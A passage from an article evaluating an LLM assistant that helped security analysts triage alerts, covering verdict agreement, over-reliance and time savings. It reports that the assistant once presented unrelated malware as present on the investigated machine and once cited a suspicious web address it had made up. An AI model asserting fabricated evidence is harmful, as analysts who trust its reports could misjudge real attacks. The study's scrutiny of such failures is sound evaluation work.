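Analysts did more than copy the verdicts. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain tickets they closed as benign involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looked suspicious in isolation but which the analysts knew was ordinary on a network full of students' devices. The Companion did not have this information.

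However, 34 of their 36 changes made the verdict less alarming, and they never overturned a "benign" verdict. All 38 benign verdicts may have been right, but if one had been a missed attack, the study would have counted it as successful agreement, because no independent analyst rechecked the tickets. Banstola and colleagues see the changes as some reassurance about over-reliance, but that reassurance applies only to false alarms, not to missed attacks.

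A genuine screenshot can also support a wrong conclusion. One alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background information. The Companion looked up that malware and reported it as though it were on the computer under investigation, although nothing connected the two. A screenshot could prove only that the malware's page existed. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

### Separating the explanation from the other help

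Analysts could have valued the Companion for its searches, writing, verdicts or reasons. They often kept its text while rejecting its judgement, as the difference between 91% and 67% shows. In 20 tickets, they used nearly all of the draft and changed only the recommendation. This is good evidence that a drafted report is useful, but it doesn't show that its reasoning improved their decisions.

Analysts seldom questioned the Companion. In 91 of the 108 tickets, they sent no message after the opening request. In the other 17, they asked for evidence six times and for an explanation once. The interface already displayed every step of an investigation, so analysts may not have needed to ask. One said they would need to "see the pathway" to the Companion's conclusion before trusting it more.

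Asking for evidence was worthwhile. In one ticket, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor its own search results. An analyst asked where the address had come from and discovered that it was made up.

The time savings are equally hard to attribute to explanations. The three main users gave different estimates of how much time the Companion saved them: 10 minutes per ticket, 40% and half. One user closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes, having earlier estimated 10 to 20 by hand, and another in 7.6 minutes, having estimated about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, having estimated 8 for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones. Nobody had timed the manual work, and the users chose which tickets to give the Companion. Any real saving could also have come entirely from automatic searches and drafting.

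In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues studied summaries written after all the decisions had been made, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents at Google. According to Banstola and colleagues, summaries that a model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained errors, while summaries that analysts wrote with its help could take less effort and read better. These benefits concern communication and would not help an analyst decide whether an alert was real.

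Microsoft reported larger benefits for decisions in a trial of its Security Copilot. According to a survey by Ndichu and colleagues, 149 novices worked 25.9% faster and were 7% more accurate with the assistant. The researchers treat these figures cautiously because Microsoft was evaluating its own product and the trial was unblinded. The assistant supplied answers and summaries as well as explanations, so even an independent replication would not isolate the effect of explanations.

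A SOC could isolate the effect of the explanations by showing analysts the assistant's search results and verdict on every ticket, but its reasons on only a random half. Other analysts would then need to recheck a sample of the closed tickets, including ones that everyone had agreed were benign, without seeing the verdicts.
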